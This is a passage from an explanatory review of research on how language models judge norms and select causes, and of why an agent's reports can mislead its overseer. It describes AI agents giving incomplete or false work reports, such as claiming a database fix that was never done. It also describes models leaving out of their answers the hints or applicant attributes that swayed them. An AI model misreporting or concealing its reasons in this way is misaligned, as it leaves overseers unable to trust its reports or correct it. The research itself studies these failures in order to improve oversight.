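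Three models from later in 2025 did almost as well. GPT-5 came closer to the average than 99.1% of participants, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro closer than 99.5%, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 closer than 98.0%. Participants could answer only in whole numbers. When the researchers rounded the models' estimates to match, GPT-4.5 still came closer than 99.6% of people and GPT-5 closer than 97.8%.

This comparison favours the models because they and the participants had different tasks. Participants rated how appropriate each behaviour was, while the models estimated the average rating. A participant who rates whistling on a bus as appropriate counts as inaccurate even if they know that most people dislike it. Strimling and colleagues reply that people rating appropriateness mostly report what they think the shared norm is, though they would like to see people and models do the same task. The models'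 knowledge is impressive even without the comparison with people. GPT-4.5's estimates explained 89% of the variation in average ratings, and GPT-5's 91%.

The mistakes are more revealing. Here are the models' estimates for four scenarios that gave several of them trouble:

| Scenario | People's average | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading in church | 6.43 | 2.73 | 8.05 | 2.35 | 4.92 |
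| Reading in class | 7.89 | 5.29 | 7.70 | 2.15 | 3.03 |
| Mumbling at the movies | 4.00 | 1.27 | 1.92 | 1.25 | 1.04 |
| Kissing at the movies | 4.57 | 7.41 | 7.53 | 6.75 | 6.11 |

People who read in church are usually reading hymns or prayers, and participants probably had that in mind. Three of the models gave ratings that would better suit someone reading a novel during the sermon, while GPT-5 erred in the other direction. Mumbling generally sounds rude, but it may be the most considerate way to talk in a cinema. Strimling and colleagues acknowledge that these explanations are guesses, but they did find that the models tended to be wrong in the same direction. Across all 555 scenarios, the errors of any two models correlated at between 0.29 and 0.60, so asking a second model is a weaker check on the first than it might seem.

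### Telling one group from another

An overseer may not share the norms of an average American. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) tested whether models can predict how norms differ between societies. They used a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies had rated 150 everyday scenarios, and asked four models to estimate each society's average rating.

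A model can go wrong here in two ways. It can misjudge how much societies differ, or it can misjudge which ones are more accepting. To measure the first, the researchers compared the spread of a model's 90 estimates with the spread of the 90 real averages. To measure the second, they calculated how well the estimates correlated with the real averages across societies. They did both for each scenario separately and then averaged the results:

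| Model | Variation between societies, as a share of the real variation | Correlation with the real pattern |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 49% | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 43% | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47% | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47% | 0.33 |

In every model's ratings, societies differed less than half as much as they really do. The correlations were also low, between 0.26 and 0.40 even after correction for noise in the data. GPT-5.4 did no better than its predecessor GPT-5. Within a single society, the models' ratings varied more across scenarios than people's did, so the models did not generally avoid extreme numbers.

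The models did best on kissing and flirting, and poorly on ordinary behaviours such as talking and reading a newspaper. In general, they identified differences between societies better when people objected to a behaviour as vulgar. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write about such differences more openly. If so, models should be weakest on habits that nobody writes down, which would include much of what is normal in a particular office.

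Telling a model more about the group helped little. Most people in the survey were students, so GPT-5 was also asked about students specifically. Its estimates changed a good deal, but their average correlation with the students' actual ratings rose only from 0.28 to 0.30. Asking in the local language helped modestly, but even then none of the four models detected the difference between Algeria and Saudi Arabia, where people had answered the same Arabic questionnaire.

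The researchers also asked the models to rate the scenarios without naming any society. For three of the four models, these ratings were closest to those the same model gave for the United States, and for the fourth the United States came second. The models defaulted to their own picture of American norms rather than to the actual ones. When the researchers compared the same ratings with the survey, between 3 and 23 other societies matched them better than the United States did.

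These results are compatible with the high scores on the American scenarios. A model can be very good at ranking behaviours from acceptable to unacceptable while representing little about how groups differ, because some rankings hold almost everywhere, such as laughing at a party being more acceptable than laughing at a funeral. An agent would need information about how an overseer differs from the average to predict which events that overseer will find abnormal.

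### Expecting too much disapproval

All four models also rated the behaviours as less acceptable than people did, by between 0.19 and 0.64 points on a five-point range. Another study found that models' predictions of what happens after someone breaks a norm were also harsher than people's. Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Right and Wrong*, collected 450 short stories about norm violations and asked 871 people how observers would react and how they should. The observer was a relative or close friend of the violator, a more distant acquaintance, or a stranger.

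People often expected observers to do nothing. This made up 22% of their answers about close relations, 38% of those about acquaintances and 60% of those about strangers. The six models, which included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, predicted more gossip and verbal confrontation than people did. The three commercial models reproduced part of the human pattern, shifting towards inaction when the observer was a stranger. But when asked what observers should do rather than what they would do, the models moved from gossip to confrontation, while people still preferred restraint.

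Some stories had only three raters, who often disagreed, so the human figures for any one story are rough. The figures are also predictions, and Rai and colleagues point out that people tend to overestimate how readily others will punish a violation. If these raters did so, the models are even further from what happens in real life.

A model that overestimates how seriously people take a broken norm might also name a rule-breaker as the cause of a bad outcome more often than people do. This is only a conjecture, because Rai and colleagues didn't ask about causes.

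### Answers that lean towards an ideal

In most of these studies, the researchers asked the models directly what people think or do. An agent writing a report isn't asked this, but whatever sense of what is normal it has will still influence the report. *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues, 2025) tests for this kind of influence. It builds on Bear and Knobe's finding that people's idea of a normal amount reflects both the average and the ideal.

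Sivaprasad and colleagues chose 500 quantities and asked GPT-4 about each in three separate prompts. For television, one prompt asked for the average number of hours a person watches in a day, and another for the ideal number. The third asked, "What is the number of hours of TV a person watches in a day?" The researchers call the answer to the third prompt a sample. If samples depended only on what is common, they should fall above and below the model's own average about equally often. After excluding failed prompts and quantities whose average and ideal were the same, the researchers found that 304 of 444 samples, or 68%, were on the same side of the average as the ideal.

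Other models leaned the same way. The results for Meta's Llama models, which are available both before and after the training that turns them into assistants, show how the tendency varies:

| Model | Samples on the ideal side, before assistant training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 54% | 61% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 61% | 64% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 62% | 69% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 61% | 72% |
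| Llama 3, 70 billion | 73% | 78% |

The lean was stronger in larger models, and assistant training increased it in every pair. It was usually present before that training, so part of it must come from the original training text. All these models are old by 2026 standards, and the trend may not have continued in newer ones.

Some of this apparent pull towards the ideal may come from a habit of giving certain numbers, especially small ones. *Exploring Value Biases* (2024), an early draft of the same work, used a different third prompt, which asked for the first number that came to mind. GPT-4 had estimated the average number of calories in a day at 2,400, but its answers to this prompt averaged 3.7. Many of its answers were around 3, whatever the topic. Since the ideal number of lies or parking tickets is lower than the average, a habit of giving small numbers will often look like a pull towards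 the ideal. The published version dropped that wording, but models still give some numbers too often. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) describes models that were supposed to draw numbers at random but kept choosing ones such as 7 and 42. Even Gemini 3.0 Pro failed to match the distributions it had to draw from. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), more than 94% of the answers were the same in some cases where all the options should have been equally likely.

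An experiment with an invented hobby avoids this problem. Sivaprasad and colleagues told GPT-4 about "glubbing" and listed the weekly glubbing hours of 100 people, which averaged about 45, with a grade for each number. In some prompts glubbing was healthy and more hours earned a better grade, while in others fewer hours did. GPT-4 reported the average accurately in both cases. But when it was asked for the first number of hours that came to mind, its answers shifted towards the better grades, according to the researchers' summary, *A Theory of LLM Sampling* (2025). A bias towards particular numbers can't explain why the answers moved in opposite directions. The result closely resembles Bear and Knobe's experiment with hunting tools, in which people also tracked the average separately from what they considered normal.

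The researchers then had GPT-4 play a doctor and estimate how many weeks a patient would take to recover. For 26 of 35 sets of symptoms, its estimate was shifted from what it called the average recovery time toward the ideal, which usually made it too short. An agent with this tendency could treat a slow but typical recovery as needing an explanation.

Sivaprasad and colleagues say that GPT-4 doesn't have the same ideals as people, because they found no correlation (−0.02) between the shifts of people and of GPT-4. This is weak evidence, because the correlation doesn't compare what people and GPT-4 consider ideal. Their measure gives the position of a sample on a scale where the average is 0 and the ideal is 1, using each respondent's own average and ideal. A correlation near zero therefore shows only that people and GPT-4 don't lean most strongly towards their ideals on the same topics.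 The answers in the early draft allow a direct comparison of ideals for a few topics, and GPT-4's were stricter on lying and cheating on taxes. It said that the ideal was 0 lies per week and 0 dollars of tax cheating, while the answers of Bear and Knobe's participants had averaged 2.75 lies and 136 dollars.

### Causes that nobody mentioned

Causal selection also depends on how the factors combine, and here too models may make different assumptions from people. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026) compared more than 20 models with 48 university students on problems in which either of two causes can produce an effect. The problems were about topics such as the weather and the economy. A simpler example is a lawn that can get wet from rain or from a sprinkler. In that example, the students and models would estimate how likely it is that it rained if the lawn is wet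 and the sprinkler was off. They didn't know how common each cause was or how reliably it worked, so there were no correct answers, and their estimates showed what they were assuming.

The researchers described those assumptions with a standard formula:

P(effect) = 1 − (1 − b)(1 − m₁)^C₁ (1 − m₂)^C₂

C₁ and C₂ are 1 if the corresponding cause is present and 0 if it isn't. The strengths m₁ and m₂ are the probabilities that each cause produces the effect when present. The background rate b is the probability that unmentioned causes produce the effect. For each participant group or model, the researchers found the parameter values that best fitted its estimates.

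Suppose it rains half the time, independently of the sprinkler. The table compares someone who leaves room for other factors with someone who takes the stated causes to be perfectly reliable and the only ones there are. The numbers are invented:

| Estimated probability | Leaves room for other factors (m = 0.6, b = 0.2) | Takes the rule literally (m = 1, b = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Lawn is wet, if only the sprinkler was on | 0.68 | 1 |
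| Lawn is wet, if there was no rain and no sprinkler | 0.20 | 0 |
| It rained, if the lawn is wet and the sprinkler was off | 0.77 | 1 |
| It rained, if the lawn is wet and the sprinkler was on | 0.56 | 0.50 |

Most models were closer to the literal column than the students were. Dettki and colleagues measure this by the difference between the average strength and the background rate, which would be 0.4 in the first column and 1 in the second. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to 1. A few models scored lower than the students when answering immediately, but matched or slightly passed them when reasoning step by step first.

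The last two rows of the table illustrate explaining away. Once you know that the sprinkler was on, you have less reason to think it rained. The probability of rain drops by 0.21 in the first column and by 0.50 in the second. The students' estimates dropped by only about 0.1, and most models' dropped by much more. Judging by the table, allowing for hidden causes seems to account for some of people's weak explaining away, which psychologists usually count as a bias. If a passer-by with a hose might have wet the lawn, the sprinkler's being off is weaker evidence of rain.

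The students also tended to think one cause was more likely if the other was present, although the instructions said that the causes were independent. This looks like a plain error, and most models avoided it.

The literal reading isn't clearly wrong. The prompts didn't specify whether to consider causes they hadn't mentioned, and it is reasonable to answer as if there were none. Outside the laboratory, though, there are almost always other causes, and an agent that ignores them will overestimate how much difference the known ones make. In the table, turning on the sprinkler when there is no rain raises the chance of a wet lawn by 0.48 for the first reasoner, but by 1 for the second.

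### Which causes a model picks

Dettki and colleagues asked for probabilities, so their results don't show which cause a model would cite. More direct evidence comes from stories that psychologists and philosophers had already tried on people. In 2023, Nie and colleagues collected such stories in MoCa and labeled features that influence people's answers, such as broken norms. BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult tests for language models, includes 187 such stories, each with the answer that most people gave. Zhang, Cong and colleagues expanded these stories into a larger test called HCR-Bench in *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning* (2025).

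In one of the stories, Janet's job is to oil the machines in a factory. One day she forgets to oil an important one. Kate, who works in human resources, knows how to oil it and notices that Janet hasn't, but does nothing, and the machine breaks down. Most people said that Kate's not oiling the machine caused the breakdown, although the story states that it wasn't her responsibility. A model that had learned simply to cite whoever neglected a duty would wrongly answer no.

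Zhang and colleagues kept 133 of the 187 stories and made 30 more by asking about a different event in an existing story. They then had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite these in new settings, which produced another 930 and brought the total to 1,093. They tested models on their own and with a procedure that makes the model work through the story in steps. The model lists the events and judges whether each was necessary for the outcome, whether it was sufficient, whether it broke a norm and whether someone intended it. Fixed rules then turn most of these judgments into an answer. The percentages of correct answers were:

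| Model | On its own | With the procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.9 | 67.5 |
| GPT-4 | 63.8 | 71.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.7 | 70.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.5 | 67.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60.2 | 65.0 |
| GPT-4o | 58.7 | 68.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.1 | 69.7 |
| QwQ-32B | 55.0 | 67.2 |

On their own, the models scored only somewhat higher than the 53.8% they would have got by answering "yes" every time. But four people who tried 100 of the stories averaged just 65.75%, which makes it less clear what should count as a correct answer.

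The correct answer here is whatever the majority said, whether the majority was 51% or 100%. Suppose 90% of people agree on half of the stories and 51% agree on the other half. A person chosen at random would give the majority answer 70.5% of the time. A model that answered "yes" to each story exactly as often as people do would get the same score, even though it matched them perfectly. A model that always gave the majority answer would score 100%, but it would treat the nearly evenly divided stories as if everyone agreed about them. On the original BIG-Bench Hard stories, people averaged 69.6%. Zhang and colleagues stress that all the models they tried on those stories passed this figure with the help of the procedure, but this doesn't mean that the models matched people's causal judgments better than another person would.

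A low score is just as ambiguous. A model that gets 65% might differ from the majority only on stories that divided people, or it might also differ where nearly everyone agreed. Telling these cases apart requires comparing the model's answers with the proportion of people who said "yes" to each story.

Another problem is that the rewritten stories keep the labels of the originals. GPT-4o was supposed to change the setting and keep the logic, but how abnormal an act seems can depend on the setting. Taking a pen against the rules is a minor matter in a philosophy department but might be serious in a prison. Zhang and colleagues checked 310 of the rewritten stories themselves and found fault with only two. This suggests that the logic was usually preserved, but it doesn't show that new participants would give the same answers as people gave for the original stories.

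The gains from the procedure are also hard to interpret, because Zhang and colleagues had used its rules to check the rewritten stories, and every story passed. A model using the procedure was therefore bound to get the right answer on those stories if it judged each factor correctly. The gains might still mean that models recognise broken norms and necessary conditions but combine them as people do only when made to. The procedure also helped on the original stories, raising GPT-4's score on questions about causes from 62.5% to 74.6%. Even so, GPT-4's answers seemed to depend heavily on whether an event passed the but-for test, which the researchers regard as a shortcut.

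Some of the original stories were followed by a question about whether a person did something intentionally, and every model did better on these than on the questions about causes. GPT-4o answered 85% of the questions about intention correctly and 55% of those about causes. A score that combines the two can therefore make a model look better at judging causes than it is.

The newest models in these tests, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, date from early 2025, and much more capable models have replaced them. The tests don't establish whether current models choose causes as people do. Newer models aren't necessarily better at this, since GPT-4, the oldest model in the table, did better on its own than both DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. The studies of norms are more recent and show more firmly that models know what Americans on average find appropriate far better than they know how a particular group differs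 from that average.

The experiments on people suggest a more informative way to test how models select causes. Researchers could ask a current model to rate the causes in four versions of the same story, in which an event is either normal or abnormal and the outcome needs either both causes or just one. A model that selects causes as people do should show both abnormal inflation and abnormal deflation. Because everything else in the story stays the same, changes in the ratings would show the effect of normality even if people disagree about the answer. Researchers could then replace the familiar norms with those of a particular workplace and see whether the model's choices change as the choices of people who work there do.

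## What goes unreported when agent and overseer disagree about what is normal

An agent could select causes exactly as people do and still mislead its overseer if the two have different ideas of what is normal. In an invented example, an AI agent manages software releases for a company. It restores the previous version of a release only if engineers skipped a certain test and traffic is at its peak. One afternoon both are true, and the agent restores the previous version. Its decision report has room for only one reason.

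In the agent's experience of many firms, engineers skip this test before 80% of releases, and 10% of releases go out at peak traffic. The overseer's firm forbids skipping tests. The overseer thinks engineers skip this one before 5% of releases, and that half of all releases go out at peak traffic.

Because the rollback needed both factors, the effect size model's formula for conjunctive structures applies. By the agent's numbers, it gives the skipped test a score of √[0.1 × (1 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8 × 0.1)], or about 0.15. The other scores work the same way:

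| Whose numbers | P(skipped) | P(peak) | Score of skipped test | Score of peak traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.88 |
| Overseer | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.16 |

The agent therefore writes, "I rolled back the release because traffic was at its peak." This is true, since the agent would have left the release alone at a quieter time. But by the overseer's numbers, the agent should have cited the skipped test as the reason.

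The result doesn't depend on the details of the model. The table sets s, the weight that people give to what actually happened, at 0. With s at 0.73, the value that best fitted Quillien and Lucas's experiments, the agent still ranks the traffic above the test (0.90 to 0.38), and the overseer still ranks the test above the traffic (0.79 to 0.53). The necessity-sufficiency model gives the same rankings. When an outcome needs two factors, both models always rank the rarer one higher, so the agent and the overseer will choose different causes whenever they disagree about which factor is rarer. If they agree about that, other differences between their estimates don't change which cause they choose. For example, if the agent had put skipped tests at 0.4 and peak traffic at 0.9, both numbers would be far from the overseer's, but it would have reported the test, as the overseer would.

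The agent's choice would even be good advice for a firm typical of those the agent has seen. By the agent's numbers, peak traffic raises the chance of a rollback by 0.8 and a skipped test by only 0.1. By the overseer's numbers, peak traffic raises it by 0.05 and a skipped test by 0.5.

### A wrong conclusion from a true report

Suppose the overseer can see in the release log that engineers skipped the test, but doesn't know the agent's rule for rolling releases back. The rule might require both the skipped test and the traffic, or either one might be enough. In experiments by Kirfel and colleagues, listeners used the cause a speaker cited to work out whether both causes were needed or one was enough, apparently by asking themselves what they would have said. If the rollback had needed both, the overseer would have cited the skipped test. The agent cited the traffic, which the overseer finds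 ordinary, so the overseer concludes that traffic alone was enough.

Participants' choices in those experiments give a rough idea of how strong this inference should be. An overseer who starts with even odds and assumes the agent shares their norms would put the probability that the rollback needed both at about 0.16. Someone who knew that the agent considers skipped tests routine and peak traffic rare would put it at about 0.73. Listeners can therefore draw opposite conclusions from the same sentence, depending on which norms they think the speaker has.

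An overseer who hasn't seen the log would make the same mistake more directly, by assuming that the test ran, as it nearly always does, and that there must have been enough traffic.

The overseer then moves all releases to quiet hours. The rollbacks stop, which seems to confirm the diagnosis. But by the overseer's own figures, engineers skip the test before about 10 of every 200 releases. The agent used to roll back about five of those, and now all of them stay live. Engineers still skip the test, and the overseer has unknowingly removed a safeguard against untested code.

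If either a skipped test or peak traffic had been enough for a rollback, the overseer would make the opposite mistake. The agent would cite the skipped test, which it finds more common than peak traffic. The overseer, who finds skipped tests abnormal, would infer that the rollback needed both factors and expect that enforcing the testing rule would be enough to prevent more rollbacks. The overseer would soon notice the mistake, because half the releases would still go out at peak traffic and the agent would keep rolling them back.

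### Four kinds of failure

The report on the release leaves out the test, which is routine for the agent, and cites the traffic, which is trivial for the overseer. These errors occur together when a report gives only one reason, but the omission is worse. If the agent had given both reasons, the overseer would have lost only a few seconds reading about the traffic. When the test is left out, the overseer has no reason to ask about it.

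The agent's own habits can also become background. One cause of the rollback was that this agent always rolls a release back instead of asking an engineer to fix the problem. The habit is present in every case the agent has handled, so on Cheng and Novick's account it is a background condition. But an overseer who compares the agent with human engineers, most of whom would have asked first, would see the habit as what set this event apart. The wife who blamed the parsnips and the doctor who blamed the ulcer differed in the same way. Leaving the habit out of the explanation is especially serious for oversight, because the overseer is there to correct the agent's habits.

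In the remaining kind of failure, the agent assigns responsibility to whoever broke the rule it has in mind. Suppose most firms the agent has seen forbid releases at peak traffic. It might then write, "I rolled back the release because Maya scheduled it for a busy afternoon." Maya did schedule it, and the release would have stayed live if she had chosen the evening. But her firm has no such rule. Under its rules, the engineers who skipped the test are responsible, and the report doesn't mention them.

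### Disagreements that data can settle, and others

If the agent and the overseer disagree only about frequencies, the firm's records can bring them into agreement. Suppose the agent gives its general experience the weight of ten releases, eight with a skipped test and one at peak traffic. It then reads the records of the firm's last 20 releases, which show one skipped test and ten releases at peak traffic. Its combined estimates are 9 out of 30 for a skipped test and 11 out of 30 for peak traffic. The skipped test is now the rarer factor, so the agent reports it.

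The agent and the overseer have to agree on which releases to count. The agent may be right that most firms skip the test, while the overseer is right that this firm seldom does. These claims don't conflict, because they are about different sets of releases.

A disagreement about rules is different because breaking a rule can be common and still be unacceptable. People blamed the professor for taking a pen, for example, even though professors usually took them. Suppose the records show that the firm's engineers skip the test before 60% of releases despite the ban, not the 5% that the overseer estimated. An agent that relied on frequencies alone would now score the test at 0.53 and the traffic at 0.65, so it would again report the traffic. But the overseer needs to hear about the skipped test even more than before.

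The agent would learn from the firm's policy that skipping tests is banned. But the policy might not specify whether the ban covers an urgent security fix, or whether a manager who has tolerated skipped tests for a year has in effect allowed them. Someone with authority has to decide such questions, and the agent can't settle them by counting releases.

A single number for normality doesn't show whether the agent and overseer disagree about what is common or about what is allowed. The overseer may rate a skipped test 0.05 for normality because it is rare, because it is forbidden, or both. An agent that learned only the number couldn't determine whether to check it against the records or the rules.

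### What work reports leave out

Real agents leave most of what they do out of their reports. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared automatic logs of coding agents' actions with the final messages the agents sent to developers. Across 5,115 sessions, the messages referred to an average of 9.4% of the actions. Much of this omission is unavoidable, since the median session had 59 actions and the median message made four claims. The comparison also overstates the omissions, because actions reported only in earlier messages counted as left out.

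In sessions where developers later changed or removed the agent's code, a sign that something had gone wrong, the final message left out slightly more, by about 1.6 percentage points. But the study didn't sort actions by how routine they were, so it doesn't show whether agents leave out what is routine for them.

In a related result, the further an agent departed from the plan it announced before starting, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the log. This is surprising if agents choose to report what was abnormal, since they should then mention departures from the plan first. However, the measure produces part of the trend. When an agent carries out its whole plan in order, every planned step is also in the log, so the report can't match the plan better than it matches the log.

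Omissions like these differ from false reports. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that reported fixing the setup of a database, although its code discarded all the commands meant to do the work. Checking the agent's claims against its code or log can expose a false report, but it would not expose the omission in the report about peak traffic, because every sentence in that report is true.

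### Do models mention what changed their answers?

To find unreported reasons, researchers change one factor in the input and see whether the model's decision changes. If it does, they check whether the explanation mentions that factor. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) defines a faithful explanation in these terms, which in effect apply the but-for test to a model's decision. The report about the release would fail this check because it doesn't mention the test that the engineers didn't run, even though the agent would not have rolled the release back if they had run it.

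In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) used this method on seven models that screened job candidates, loan applicants and university applicants. They produced pairs of applications that differed in a single attribute and looked for attributes that shifted a model's decisions but that the model seldom cited as a reason. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the applicant belonged to a minority religion, but it cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair with identical finances, it treated debt as a decisive objection to one applicant and as outweighed by good credit for the other.

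The shifts were small, between 1.5 and 6 percentage points, and the models differed in how much they disclosed. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related attribute in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1.

Arcuschin and colleagues point out that some of the unmentioned attributes may be legitimate criteria. In their experiment, two of the models favoured loan applications written in a formal tone. Whether a bank's overseer needs to hear about this depends on whether the bank considers tone a proper basis for lending, which the experiment can't determine.

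Many current models write out their reasoning before giving an answer, and they may mention a factor in the reasoning but not in the answer. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave 12 models multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer. In 10,506 cases, the model chose the wrong answer that the hint suggested. The table shows how often words related to the hint appeared in each place:

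| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Reasoning doesn't | 0.5% | 11.8% |

An overseer who read only the answers would have missed the hint about two thirds of the time. The share of cases in which only the reasoning mentioned it ranged from 19.6% for one model to 94.7% for another. These figures are approximate because Young searched for keywords, including common words such as "pattern" and "source", which can appear for other reasons. Some of the wrong answers may also have been mistakes the model would have made without a hint.

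Where models mentioned a hint depended heavily on its type. When the hint was a professor's opinion, models mentioned it in both the reasoning and the answer in 58.8% of cases. When it came from unauthorised information, they mentioned it only in the reasoning in 62.7% of cases. If models left out whatever seemed ordinary, we would expect the reverse, because a leaked answer is surely stranger than an expert's opinion. Young suggests that training may be responsible. If training rewards only the final answer, models may learn to keep anything that would look suspicious out of it.

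Where a model gets information also affects whether it reports using it. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues...*, tested whether 15 models would say so when they tailored an answer to a user's preferences, such as conservative or liberal politics. The models received the same evidence of the preference either in the user's message or from a tool, as an agent does when it opens a file. The evidence was either a plain summary or raw material, such as emails and browser history, from which the model had to infer the preference.

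All 15 models acknowledged the tailoring in their reasoning less often when the text came from a tool rather than a user message, and less often when they had to infer the preference. The gap between user messages and tools ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points across models. The main findings held when a second model judged the same transcripts, though it gave higher rates of acknowledgment overall. The experiment was about preferences, but the result is worrying for agents at work because they get much of their information from logs, emails and files. In the release example, the agent would learn about the skipped test from a log entry.

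Asking a model afterwards for its reasons may not reveal the one it left out. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) classified 3,578 justifications that models gave for answers they had changed. The most common kind in every version of the experiment was a rationalisation based on the content of the question. Some models instead appealed to other people or to a consensus, although the prompt mentioned neither. The researchers treat this analysis as exploratory.

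### Why a reason might go unmentioned

These studies measure omission, but none of them shows that differing norms cause it. They change the facts of a case, not what the model has learned to regard as normal. To test the role of norms, researchers would need to keep the decision and its causes the same, give one agent a history in which skipped tests are common and another a history in which they are rare, and compare the reasons the two agents report.

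Without such an experiment, several other explanations remain possible. One is that a model can't report the hint's influence because it never decided at any single moment to follow the hint. *Thought Branches* (2025) suggests that a hint may act as a subtle bias that builds up mostly unseen as the model reasons. Young's results count against this as a complete explanation, because the reasoning usually did mention the hint.

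Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that an explanation can leave out a hint without being unfaithful. Any explanation in words has to compress a complicated computation, so it will be incomplete. If that is why a hint goes unmentioned, they reason, the model should mention it at least once when it explains itself repeatedly. They tested this on three small models. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 explanations mentioned it rose to nearly 90% for one model but stayed below 50% for the other two. Repetition hardly raised the chance when the hint was in the metadata or consisted of black squares marking an answer.

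Their argument is right about explanations in general. The report about peak traffic is incomplete in this way, and it would be unreasonable to call it a lie. But an overseer usually reads one report, not 16, and an incomplete report can still lead them to the wrong remedy, so it matters to them which causes the agent selects when it can't mention them all.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes another way to judge an explanation, by whether it helps people predict what the model will do in similar cases. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found that models' explanations improved the predictions of both human participants and other models, though the size of the benefit depended on how the researchers constructed the similar cases.

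The release example shows why that choice matters. Suppose the overseer has read that the agent rolled back the release because of peak traffic. They would correctly predict that the agent will leave a release alone at a quiet hour, but they would wrongly predict that it will roll back a fully tested release at peak traffic.

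## Choosing reasons by what the overseer expects

An agent could avoid reports like the one about peak traffic by citing the reason its overseer would find abnormal. Much of the AI research on selecting causes goes back to Tim Miller's review *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Miller thought most researchers in the field relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation, so he surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy and the social sciences. He concluded, among other things, that systems should try to identify abnormal causes.

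Another lesson was that explanations are contrastive. Someone who asks why an event happened usually wants to know why it happened rather than something else. If they don't name the alternative, Miller suggests comparing the event with the normal case. A program that diagnoses glaucoma could point out how the patient differs from a typical person without the disease. This leaves open whose idea of normal the program should use. Miller's answer would presumably involve the listener, since he also stresses that people fit explanations to what they think the listener believes.

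Researchers have since built several systems along these lines. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (2019) used causal models to answer "why" and "why not" questions about agents playing the strategy game StarCraft II, and its explanations did better than two alternatives in a study with 120 participants. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applied the counterfactual effect size model to self-driving cars. Its program rewinds the traffic to before the car's decision and simulates many ways it could have continued. People rated the program's explanations at least as highly as human-written ones. But the simulations come from a predictive model of the traffic, so what counts as usual doesn't depend on what the passenger expects. *From Feature Importance to Natural Language Explanations Using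 LLMs with RAG* (2024) equates abnormality with having a large influence on the decision. That loses the distinction between abnormal causes and background conditions, because background conditions can also have a large influence, as oxygen does on a fire.

### Explaining a plan by correcting a model

Research on automated planning offers a method that starts from the listener's expectations. A planner looks for the cheapest series of actions that reaches a goal. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, argue that a robot has to explain its plan when the plan doesn't look like the best one to the person watching. The robot has its own model of the task and an estimate of the person's model. Each model lists the starting conditions, the goal, and what every action requires, changes and costs. The method, called model reconciliation, works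 as follows:

1. The robot finds the cheapest plan in its own model.
2. It checks whether that plan is also the cheapest in its estimate of the person's model. If so, there is nothing to explain.
3. Otherwise, it lists the differences between the two models.
4. It looks for the smallest set of corrections to the person's model that would make the plan the cheapest there too, and reports those corrections.

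In symbols, if π is the plan and H′ is the person's model after the corrections, the explanation is complete when

C(π, H′) = C*(H′)

where C(π, H′) is the cost of the plan in the corrected model and C*(H′) is the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. Every correction has to agree with the robot's own model.

Suppose a hospital robot can deliver medicine by a short corridor at a cost of 5, by a long corridor at a cost of 8, or across a yard. It takes the long corridor, and a nurse wonders why. The nurse's model differs from the robot's in three ways. A fallen cabinet blocks the short corridor, but the nurse thinks it is clear. The nurse thinks the yard route costs 12, but it costs 7. The nurse also thinks the yard gate is open, but it is locked. The table shows how the routes would look to the nurse after various reports:

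| The robot reports | Short corridor | Long corridor | Yard | Best route for the nurse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 8 | 12 | Short corridor |
| The yard costs 7 | 5 | 8 | 7 | Short corridor |
| The gate is locked | 5 | 8 | Closed | Short corridor |
| The cabinet | Closed | 8 | 12 | Long corridor |
| The cabinet, and the yard costs 7 | Closed | 8 | 7 | Yard |
| The cabinet, and the gate is locked | Closed | 8 | Closed | Long corridor |

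No explanation works without the cabinet, and the cabinet is enough on its own, so it is all the robot needs to report.

This closely resembles causal selection by the listener's norms. The explanation leaves out how the two corridors compare because the nurse already knows that, and it cites the blockage because the nurse didn't expect it. But model reconciliation supplies only facts the person lacks, whereas people often cite causes the listener already knows. If the nurse knew about the cabinet but hadn't worked out how it affected the robot's route, the two models would be the same and the robot would have nothing to report. Chakraborti and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the person can plan as well as the robot.

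The fifth row of the table shows that learning more can invalidate a short explanation. If the nurse learns that the yard route costs only 7, the long corridor will look like a mistake again. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if learning more of the robot's model can't invalidate it. Here, a monotonic explanation would also have to mention the locked gate.

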